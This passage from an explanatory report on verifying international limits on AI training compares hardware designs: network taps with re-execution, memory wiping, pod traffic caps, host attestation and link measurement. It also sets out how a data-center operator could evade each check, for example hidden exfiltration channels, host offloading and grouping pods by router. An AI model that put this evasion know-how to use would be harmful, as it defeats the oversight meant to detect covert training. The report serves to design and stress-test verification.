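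Computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party perform the same checks and must agree before any result leaves the room, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Both sides must trust simple optical parts, such as fiber splitters, which they can inspect. The arrangement also needs guards, cameras and shielding against hidden transmissions.

The amount of rerunning does not grow with the size of the data center. If a fraction p of the operator's reports is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

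P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, a verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one report in a thousand. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Moving the optimizer to the host does not change what the tap records, because the host CPU is inside the pod. Gradients and weights pass between CPU and accelerator without crossing the monitored link, and an update on the accelerator would not cross it either. A covert training run could stay entirely inside one pod, but its results would be useful only if the weights left the pod or the trained model answered requests there. Weights leaving the pod would show up as unexplained traffic, and exact re-execution should reveal whether the covertly trained model had answered requests.

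An operator might try to send weights out through a hidden channel, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks such channels can be held below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending the example model's 16 GB of weights would take about four years. Sending a 100 MB set of LoRA parameters would take about nine days, so small fine-tuning runs would be much harder to contain.

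Memory checks would help with runs that stay inside a pod. Monfared and colleagues' test fills memory with random data and times requests for it. It covered only the accelerator, and offloading weakened it. Cankaya's version also fills the host's memory and drives, so it would erase an offloaded optimizer state. Wiping a pod's memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its drives would take hours. The design is still unproven because, as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's by response time.

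Monitoring declared training is harder because the accelerators exchange far more data than inference pods send out. The closed group might have to include the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to cover the fast links between machines. Baker and colleagues estimate that such links carry around 100 GB per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps could keep only samples. Offloading would not hide the gradients that accelerators in different servers exchange over those links.

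Cankaya also worries about false alarms. A mismatch might come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Treating every fault as a violation would destroy an agreement, but dismissing faults too easily would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand and an agreed series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last.

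### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical without inspecting their contents. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit connections between accelerators. A fixed set lets each chip communicate quickly only with chips in its own group. An adjustable cap limits how many chips can connect, and a regulator can change it. They warn that an operator might get around limits on direct connections by sending data through the host CPUs over PCIe. Fixed sets also complicate repairs, because large clusters regularly need replacement chips.

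Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* limits traffic at the edge of each pod, so sending data through the host would not avoid the limit. In the example, a pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs serving a 6-trillion-parameter model. The limit is 1 gigabit per second in each direction, about twice what the heaviest inference should need. A router also sends each request to a random pod, so an operator cannot easily direct training data from one pod to another.

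The estimates, which Anthropic's Claude produced, concern covert training of a model ten times as large. It would not fit in one pod, so the operator would have to divide its layers among S pods. For each token, data must cross from pod to pod in the forward pass and back again in the backward pass:

slowdown ≥ R × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

R is the number of tokens per second a pod could train on without the limit (12,000), b is the data per crossing (about 32 KB), f is the fraction of pods that hold the layers needed next, and β is the limit in bytes (125 MB per second).

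Offloading affects this result even though the verification does not look for the update. With GPU memory alone, the model needs 36 pods and training becomes about 7,800 times slower. If the operator also uses the CPUs' memory, 16 pods are enough and training is about 1,500 times slower. Lucid Computing's conservative estimate of about 350 times assumes that the operator can use this extra memory without a penalty and also compresses the data fourfold.

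The limit does little to prevent the training of models that fit in one pod. At 16 bytes per parameter, a pod's GPU memory could hold the training state of a model with about 840 billion parameters, not counting activations. Adding the CPUs' memory raises this to about 1.9 trillion. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes, one pod would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations for new models in about 40 days, and the cap of 10²³ for further training of existing models in four days. Lucid Computing excludes such runs from its claims and would leave them to a later system based on recomputation.

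The limit could also become much weaker if the operator chose which pods shared a router. Grouping pods that held the same layers could reduce the slowdown to as little as 25-fold. The proposed remedy is for auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

In return, the verifier would not need the operator's weights, user data or exact software settings, and rounding differences would not matter. The design would still constrain honest operators. They would have to run web searches and other tools outside the pods, and loading a new 6-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take at least 13 hours. They could therefore release a new model daily but not hourly, unless they changed only a small part of it. Lucid Computing had not yet built the system or tested it against attacks when it published the design.

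### Attesting the host and measuring its link

Two additions would address offloading. The first is to attest the host CPU as well as the accelerator. Baker and colleagues' certificates already assume that both have the necessary security features. *Part II* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes systems in which keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start and of any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs could find the optimizer in them. But the operator could run other software that keeps no such record, so the verifier would still need to account for all the machines' time. Petrie and Aarne think this approach would be fast to deploy but probably insecure against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted access to the hardware.

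The second design measures traffic between host and accelerator. In the worked example, each full update moves 16 GB of gradients to the host and 16 GB of weights back. Relying on volume alone would cause false alarms, because activation offloading also moves data both ways. A verifier who could sample the contents could check whether the incoming weights matched a registered model, but encryption on the link would prevent this unless the operator shared the keys. On a superchip, the link is inside the package, so a separate probe could not easily reach it.

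### How much each design relies on the optimizer step

The table orders the designs by how much they rely on seeing the optimizer step, from least to most. Traffic limits come first but do not cover training inside a single pod, so the order is not a ranking of overall strength.

| Design | What the verifier needs from the optimizer step | Effect of running it on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic limits between pods | Nothing | Smaller slowdown, because each pod can hold more |
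| Network taps, re-execution and memory wiping | Nothing | Little, if the checks cover host memory |
| Weight-identity checks | Changed weights in the model that gives the answers | None |
| Snapshots and recomputation | Changed weights in accelerator memory, plus the optimizer state for reruns | The operator must supply the state from the host |
| Host-link measurement | Gradients going out and weights coming back | Creates the signal |
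| Code attestation | The update's code, to tell training from discarded gradients | The verifier must attest the host too |

Power tests that look for the brief quiet period of an update on the accelerator would come below all of these.
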